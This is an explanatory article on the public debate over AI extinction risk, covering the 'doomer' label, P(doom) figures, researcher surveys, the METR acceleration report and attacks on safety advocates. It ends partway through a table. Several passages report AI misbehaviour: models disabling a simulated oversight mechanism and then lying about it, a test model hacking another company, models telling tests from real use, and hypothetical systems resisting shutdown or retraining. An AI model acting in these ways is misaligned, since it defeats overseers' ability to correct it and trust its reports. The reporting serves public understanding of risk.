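# Cautious experts and apocalyptic messaging in the public debate about AI risk

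## Who gets called an AI doomer, and what do they claim?

"AI doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who takes seriously the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. The term spread after several scientists who had built the field began to warn the public about this risk in 2023. Critics call the warnings speculation, marketing, or a bid for control of a new industry. People on all sides also argue about whether the warnings inform the public or merely frighten it.

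Much of this argument starts in confusion because people use "AI doomer" for both a scientist who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten and a writer who expects everyone to die. The terms "cautious expert" and "apocalyptic message" are clearer. A *cautious expert* has technical knowledge of AI and argues for slower or more closely checked development, whatever probability of disaster they give. An *apocalyptic message* is a public statement centred on human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Many cautious experts never issue one.

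### Why some researchers are worried

Programmers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data and correct them with feedback, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes developers reward a goal that is a poor substitute for the one they intend. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. In other cases, the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

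An agent that misses a coin is harmless, but the worry is about far more capable systems that could act for long periods without supervision, write and run software, and recognise when someone is testing them. If such a system had a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, switching it off or retraining it would interfere with that goal, so it might act to prevent both. Researchers call the outcome *loss of control*, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a slow version, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

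Mass harm could also come from people who use AI as a tool. A system that can explain laboratory work to a student can also help someone who wants to make a weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts, who met in London in April 2026, that AI is lowering the expertise such misuse requires. It is hard to assess how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back.

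None of this shows that today's systems could take over anything. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, although researchers had seen crude versions of several of them in the laboratory. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then given a false account of what they did. An incident outside the laboratory followed in July 2026, when an AI model that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another company, Hugging Face. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, still calls current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but it takes that judgement from the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in February, before the incident.

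### Existential risk, P(doom) and technical risk

*Existential risk* is the risk that humans go extinct or permanently lose control over the future. By this definition, people could survive an existential catastrophe.

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on an internet forum, apparently in 2009. The figure depends on what the speaker counts as doom, so headlines could report different numbers for the same person. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, wrote in April 2023 that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover.

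The figure depends just as much on what the speaker assumes. Suppose someone gives one chance in three that a company builds superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human minds) by a certain date, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if that happens. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, the overall estimate is

P(doom) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built) = 1/3 × 30% = 10%.

That person can truthfully tell one interviewer 30% and another 10%. Real figures differ in the same way. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives 50% on the assumption that superintelligence arrives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gives "more than 10%" for the next decade without that assumption, so the two may disagree much less than it appears.

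*Technical risk* means the ways AI systems can fail or be misused, and what tests can and cannot show about them. Most technical risks, such as faulty code, invented facts or a chatbot that helps a fraudster, are nowhere near existential. Test results from before a system's release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards, a problem known as the "evaluation gap". Some models now distinguish a test from real use, so a reassuring result may hide a dangerous capability. A person's P(doom), whether high or low, does not show how much they know about technical risk.

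### The views behind the label

The mildest view that attracts the word "doomer" is that extinction is plausible enough to act on. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on the methods behind modern AI, both hold it. Bengio gave about 20% in 2023. Hinton said in 2024 that his own reading of the arguments put the risk above 50%, and that he came down to 10–20% once he allowed for the views of others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said 10–25%. (The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%.)

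In May 2023 all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of others signed it too, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A person could sign it without thinking extinction is likely, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

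A smaller group thinks a catastrophe is highly probable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of a cautionary forecast called *AI 2027*, put the probability at 70–80% in April 2025. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a safety team at Anthropic, put it at 85% the same month.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, hold that human extinction is close to certain on the present course. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers cannot choose what an AI system ends up pursuing, because they grow systems through training and do not design them piece by piece. They conclude that a superintelligence would almost surely pursue something other than human welfare and would defeat any human attempt to stop it. Their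 prediction applies if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they want governments to prevent that. Many people who share their worry about training reject their near-certainty about extinction.

Hardly anyone in this debate believes that the end is coming and effort is pointless, which is what "doomer" often implies in arguments about climate change. People who believed that would have little reason to write a book about prevention. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has proposed replacing the label with bands based on P(doom), though their names have not caught on. They include "AGI-wary" for roughly 2–20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20–80% and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever people can do.)

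### Who uses the word

People called "AI doomers" mostly get the label from their opponents. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who has studied the AI safety scene in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget for *Beyond AI doomerism* that he had never heard anyone in it call themselves a doomer. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told the same outlet that the word is "basically a group signifier" among accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Many of the people given the label would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which draws on interviews with 20 of them. The same article quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's AI czar, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong."

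Gary Marcus, who has long rejected predictions of imminent AGI, also uses the label, but he criticizes doomers for a different reason. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that by insisting AGI was near, they sped up the race they wanted to slow. A few people partly accept the label. The essay *the basic case for doom* is by a writer who claims to be "not as much of a doomer as some people" and would bet on humanity surviving.

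Polemical writers use "doomer" so broadly that readers learn almost nothing about a person's beliefs from the label. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* opens its list of influential doomers with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, puts Altman and Amodei in the same camp as Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both men's companies of "gambling with our lives".

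### Probability, tone and demand

Much of the confusion about the term "doomer" comes from failing to distinguish the probability of catastrophe a speaker gives, the tone they take, and the policy they ask for.

How alarmed people sound is a poor guide to the probability they assign to catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported that when Amodei gave his 10–25%, he added that otherwise things would go "really, really great". AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* recounts that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when an interviewer asked for her P(doom), and then put it at about 15%. Hubinger's number falls in the same range, but he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Bengio's published estimate is about twice Hubinger's minimum, but he presented the international safety report in measured, official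 language. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, he calls the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge". Coxon alleges that some of this calm is for show, and that executives who choose sensible phrasing for the press admit to fear in private. That is one man's account, but it is a reason not to assume that people who sound calm have low estimates.

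Their demands vary just as much. Hubinger asked for no particular policy in the passages quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, and he said he thought the risk from present models was low. Coxon's post was at least as stark but contained no percentage of his own. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities, though he called himself optimistic about coordination. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a shutdown of advanced AI development, a week after an open letter proposed a six-month pause. The extinction statement published that May contained no specific policy demand.

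### One estimate in three registers

Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. She could put it in any of these ways (the wordings are invented):

| Register | Wording |
|---|---|
| Calm | "I put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next ten years at about 10%. We will probably avoid it, and there is research that could bring the figure down." |
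| Urgent | "There is a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. You would not board a plane with those odds, and we have little time to improve them." |
| Apocalyptic | "We are building the thing that could end the human race. Within ten years every child you know could be dead. I put it at 10%." |

All three rows have the same event, deadline and probability, and the same evidence would count for or against each. Humanity's survival over the next ten years would not refute any of them, since each implies a 90% chance of survival.

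The three versions emphasize different parts of the estimate. The calm version mentions the more likely outcome. The urgent version adds a comparison and a time frame. The apocalyptic version puts the number last, where an editor can easily cut it. Removing the number changes the claim, because "could" is compatible with both 1% and 90%.

She could also restate the number in two ways that are both correct but sound like different opinions. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%). The same 10% multiplied by a world population of roughly 8 billion is 800 million expected deaths.

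No row in the table includes a policy. The calm speaker could demand an international ban on training larger models, and the apocalyptic one could ask only that companies publish their safety tests. To get from the 10% estimate to either demand, a speaker also needs premises about how much the measure would reduce the risk, what it would cost and whether rivals would comply. People who agree on the 10% can disagree about any of these premises.

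### Chronology

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
- **1 May 2023:** News breaks that Hinton has left Google, a step he took, as Fortune (2023) reported, so that he could speak more freely.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
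- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **April 2026:** A man throws a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, an attack that Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, links to his belief that AI would end the human race.
- **8–9 September 2026:** Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic, and a day later, CBS News reported, Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

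## How far do the starkest warnings go beyond what AI researchers believe?

Both sides of this debate make claims about expert opinion that surveys of AI researchers do not support as stated. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon's claim, made as he left Anthropic, that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Others say that only a fringe of experts takes extinction seriously, which is further from the survey data than Coxon's claim.

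### What researchers answer

Most of the numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It did not publish the 2024 survey until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

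Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question. Those who got the general version estimated how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version narrowed the cause to people's inability to control advanced AI, and a third added a limit of 100 years. The median answer to the general version was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across all three versions (1,489 answers), 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

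The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives its results for the general version as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median therefore doubled in a year, but the change is less dramatic than it sounds. Respondents favor round numbers, so the median tends to jump between 5% and 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents already gave at least 10%, depending on the question (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). A fairly small shift in answers could raise the median to 10%, and the mean rose by only about two points.

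Respondents who worry about catastrophe disagree about policy. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted, but the surveys used different questions and respondents, so comparing them cannot establish a trend.

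A chatbot asked about existential risk from AI will probably also answer 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10.0% to the AI Impacts question, and that their answers varied far less than those of human experts. The models have probably absorbed the published polls in training, so their agreement adds no evidence.

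### Objections to the wording, the funding and the sample

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 questions after reading them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents were told to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. His complaint is fair for other parts of the questionnaire, but the three extinction questions contain no such assumption.

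Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Respondents had to imagine their own scenario, and two people who both wrote 10% may have had quite different events in mind. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges a similar problem in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her question combines extinction with "disempowerment", and she cannot tell how much of an answer belongs to each, though she sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a small part. The January 2024 headlines that announced a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore misreported the result.

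Small changes in a question can also change the answers greatly. In the 2024 edition, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. The effect was even larger in an earlier study of extinction risk, where respondents were first told about some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who really believed in a one-in-a-million risk would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her reply answers the worry about rounding, but does less to address the suspicion that many respondents have no settled number and make one up to suit the format.

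Critics object that AI Impacts has taken money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Grace says that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. Her reply only partly answers the objection, because researchers can share their funders' outlook without trying to please them.

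Grace's better reply was to test whether worried people produced the result. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit in protest at the questions about risk. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about that subject had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. AI safety enthusiasts may well have been more likely to respond, but the median does not depend on them.

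The gaps in the sample are harder to dismiss. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts itself thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. So the sample underrepresents people who study the harms AI does today, and probably also the people Coxon was talking about. Nine in ten of those invited in 2024 did not reply, so their views are unknown.

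### Why only 3% call extinction their greatest worry

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". She sorted the replies by hand, and about 3% named existential risk.

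No single worry accounted for a large share of the replies, however. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 4% named the alignment and control of AI, and 1% named human disempowerment. Adding these to the replies about existential risk gives at most about 8%, close to the share for misinformation. Even that total overstates concern about catastrophe, since not everyone who worries about control has a catastrophe in mind. The sample is also weakened by a low response rate, which AI Impacts puts at 4%.

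The larger difficulty is that the UCL team and AI Impacts asked about different things. A researcher's greatest worry reveals little about the probability she gives to something else. Here are 100 imaginary researchers:

| Number of researchers | Chance each gives of extinction or disempowerment | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | Misuse or privacy |
| 30 | 5% | Misinformation or jobs |
| 27 | 10% | Criminals who use AI |
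| 3 | 40% | Extinction |

The hundred researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Three of them name extinction as their greatest worry, though 60 put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. The 27 who say 10% are consistent in worrying more about the fraud they expect this year than about a disaster that might come at some unknown date.

The 2024 AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern among actual researchers. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. But when they rated scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% said the spread of false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% said so about powerful AI with badly set goals. Karanam's data are therefore good evidence that most researchers are preoccupied with other issues, but poor evidence that they consider extinction far-fetched.

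### Do the calm researchers know less?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that its operators can switch off if it misbehaves. Those in the other see future AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Respondents split fairly evenly on these points. About 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

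The disagreement is narrower than the two clusters suggest. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both, which is a sensible position that the word "doomer" doesn't describe.

Field found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. He asked about terms such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as avoiding shutdown. According to his table, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. This contradicts his abstract, which says that only 21% had heard of it. He suggests starting by teaching these concepts better.

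Ignorance may keep people calm, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to take up safety research and learn its vocabulary. Field's sample cannot separate the two explanations. Most of his safety researchers came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, to which he also belonged. They numbered about ten at most, and their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered the questions about beliefs. One of his test terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. A person who recognises it has probably spent time among people who worry about extinction.

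A sceptic could also use the argument from ignorance against the most concerned respondents, saying that they worry because they don't know how the systems work. Field found that these respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

The AI Impacts data are a better test of whether ignorance keeps researchers' estimates low, because the sample is much larger. In 2023, researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as the rest, and those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Having thought about a subject is not quite the same as knowing its concepts, but ignorance seems to have a small effect at most.

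Self-selection, on the other hand, can produce large gaps. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to come, and partly to a slightly different question and the two years between the surveys. Field's correlation is probably real, but it isn't a good reason to treat calm researchers as uninformed.

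### The alarm of November 2026

All these surveys predate the latest rise in alarm. In November 2026 Mother Jones collected statements from well-known people in AI safety who had become much more frightened within weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, would come in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he had already warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The change was mostly in timing, as people who had feared rogue superintelligence in perhaps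 a decade now feared it within a few years.

The most influential new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the main estimate, which is that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

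METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI itself, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. The figure of 1.9 for the acceleration is also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

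Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. He may be right, but without those details readers have to trust METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic but depends on it for access, and one of the report's authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

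The report alarmed people who already expected trouble. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that "we are running out of time" and pointed out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. That deserves some weight, because the result exceeded an informed forecast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said that the debate most urgently needs far more and better evidence. She and Christiano are married, so their warnings may not be independent.

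Even a firm figure of 2 would measure only how fast scores rise on well-specified tests. To predict extinction from that, one must also assume that the acceleration will reinforce itself until AI far exceeds human ability, that the resulting systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will be unable to stop them. METR's evidence is relevant to the first assumption but hardly at all to the other two.

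Even that first step is disputed. OpenAI published richer data on its own models in the same month and found that their rate of progress on a similar measure had increased only slightly. Sceptics add that recent gains came with huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue, and that progress on simulated tests is often less visible in real work. The METR report is a good reason to take short timelines more seriously, but it does not provide a probability of catastrophe, and no comparable survey has yet measured whether the wider field's estimate has changed.

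### Where the public statements fall

The 2024 AI Impacts answers provide a rough scale for comparing individual estimates. Most of the estimates below come from the list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Marcus Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown and comes second-hand from Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Neel Nanda's comes from a series of interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

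| Estimate | Share of surveyed researchers | Public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 49% | Yann LeCun (under 0.01%) |
| 10% to just under 25% | 25% | Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%), Yoshua Bengio (20%), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (at least 10%) |
| 25% or more | 26% | Geoffrey Irving (about 50%), Marcus Williams of OpenAI (70% within three years), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (over 80%), Eliezer Yudkowsky (over 95%) |

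An estimate of 10% or 20% is therefore ordinary among AI researchers, and one of 50% is high but has company. Near-certainty is another matter. AI Impacts' published averages limit how many respondents can share Yudkowsky's view. Suppose a share *x* answered 95% or more and everyone else sat at the bottom of their band (0%, 10% or 25%). The mean would then be

0.25 × 10 + (0.26 − *x*) × 25 + *x* × 95 = 9 + 70*x*.

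The actual mean was 18.2%, so *x* cannot exceed about 13%. The true share must be lower, since it is implausible that all the others chose the lowest number available to them.

The table makes people who attach a deadline look less alarmed than they are. Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers a single decade, and according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. Most survey respondents had no deadline, and all of them could count permanent disempowerment as well as death. A person who gives 10% for extinction alone within ten years is therefore more alarmed than a respondent who gave the same number. Forecasts of extinction alone tend to be lower. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance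 of extinction from AI this century near 3%.

The date in Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" has the same problem. Researchers who gave machines an even chance of matching people at every task by 2042 probably did not place most of their 10% before 2030. His claim may be truer of staff at the leading companies, but no representative survey of them exists. The closest substitute is the set of interviews that includes Nanda's, but Palisade Research, the nonprofit that conducted them, acknowledges that it found participants through its own contacts and that people from safety teams were overrepresented. Coxon himself wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Some of the people building AI hold the view he attributes to them, but nobody has shown that most do.

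The claim that experts expect a catastrophe is different again, because a catastrophe can be much less severe than extinction. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reported that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic. The threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses.

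Half of the researchers who answered the survey gave at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction or something comparably permanent, and the median has been at least 5% in every edition since 2016. Most AI researchers probably expect humanity to survive, but extinction is not a fringe concern among them. Mother Jones calls Christiano's six-month warning of a government overthrown by May an outlier, and reports that even within the AI safety community most people think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

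## How are safety researchers discredited, and when is the criticism fair?

Many people who reject warnings of extinction try to discredit those who voice them, lowering an audience's trust by attacking their motives, character, group or record instead of their claims. Some of these attacks are fair. A forecaster's record is relevant to her next forecast, and it is reasonable to ask what a company would gain from new rules it requests.

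Opponents make five main charges against people who warn about AI risk. They call these people irrational, accuse them of chasing profit, describe them as a funded movement or a cult, point to failed predictions, and blame them for violence.

### "Hoax" and "doomer"

On 14 September 2026 President Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, and he called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he was responding to calls for more government oversight from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who each run a leading AI company. The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’* collects other posts from that day, in which he said the same people had once warned about climate change and told "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. Axios covered the dispute in *I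 am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), under a headline about "Trump's war on AI doomers".

Calling a warning a "hoax" implies that the people giving it are lying, while calling them "doomers" implies that they sincerely believe something foolish. Trump's own position was milder than either word suggests. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reported that he spoke by phone to a technology summit on the same day and repeated that the whole thing was a hoax, but added that "we have to be a little bit careful".

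In March 2023, Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had made a much better case for the charge of irrationality. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprints his complaint that discussions of AI as an existential threat ignore cognitive psychology, sociology, the history of technology and "real AI". He blamed a "bad epistemic habit" of starting with a couple of assumptions and reasoning abstractly from there, adding one dubious assumption after another.

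Long chains of reasoning weaken quickly. If an argument needs five steps, and each is 60% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 8% likely (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). Someone who found every step persuasive could end up far too confident. But 8% is close to the surveyed researchers' median of 10%, and it is still a large chance of losing everything. Pinker's criticism is therefore stronger against near-certainty than against Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain, can reply that many routes lead to the same disaster, so his conclusion survives if one of them is ruled out. The critic then has to examine the other routes.

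That argument bears directly on whether the warning is true. The word "doomer" adds nothing to it, because it doesn't identify a faulty step.

### Profit and regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control over their regulator, usually to keep competitors out. Sacks said that Anthropic's lobbying threatened America's AI start-ups. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account in Sacks's favour, traces the accusation to a podcast in May 2025. On it he called job losses and uncontrollable superintelligence "legitimate things to worry about", but said that Anthropic hyped them far beyond the evidence and had an agenda. In August 2026 he attacked a proposed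 body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences.

David Sacks made the fullest version of the charge in a post on 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the post. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frighten them, arguing that their companies have a duopoly on the most advanced AI and don't need anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption so that they could form a cartel, and an approval process that would replace product liability. He also said that METR, which they want as an evaluator of their competitors, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He denied that slowing down would be a sacrifice,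 because customers already prefer predictable products and a serious AI-enabled cyberattack would expose the companies to enormous claims.

The economics behind the charge are sound. Suppose mandatory tests cost each developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but all of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $50 million. A large company can therefore welcome a rule that hurts it a little and its smaller rivals a lot, even if its executives sincerely believe in the danger.

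Trump and Vice President JD Vance described different effects of the rules. According to the hostile account in The Dossier, Vance suggested the companies' campaign might be a "Trojan horse" that would protect established firms. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule cannot both entrench Anthropic and bankrupt it, and which it would do depends on details neither man discussed, such as the size of the companies covered and the cost of compliance.

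Sacks's advice to "go ahead" has a similar problem. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he warned that China would "race ahead" if America paused all development. If competitors could overtake the whole country, they could also overtake two companies that slowed down alone, which is why those companies want limits that bind everyone. Altman said he needed the government's help with international coordination. But Sacks has a point about smaller steps, because companies that claim a widening lead could give up some of it without waiting for Congress.

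Other critics think that warnings about AI's dangers help companies sell it. In *Security expert*, Crilly (2026) reported one expert's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were "pure hype". Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown, calls the practice "doom trolling", and the linguist Emily Bender argued in 2023 that a machine capable of taking over the world must sound amazing to customers. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* develops her point, arguing that enthusiasts and doomers both describe the technology as immensely powerful, so journalists who interview only those two groups leave that claim unquestioned.

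The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* replies that Jacob Coxon's denunciation of his former employer was an odd way to advertise the company. The article also cites a Pew poll in which the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. The poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can impress investors while it frightens the public. The marketing theory is harder to apply to the many cautious experts who have nothing to sell, such as Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely, and the researchers who answered surveys anonymously.

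The accusers also stand to gain, so comparing motives cannot settle the dispute. Sacks has invested in SpaceX and Facebook, which both now have AI businesses that compete with Anthropic. Jensen Huang, who called the alarm "made up" according to The Dossier, heads Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down.

### When a motive matters

A speaker's motive matters only when listeners can't check the evidence and must take the claim on trust.

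| Claim | Who can check it | How much the speaker's motive matters |
|---|---|---|
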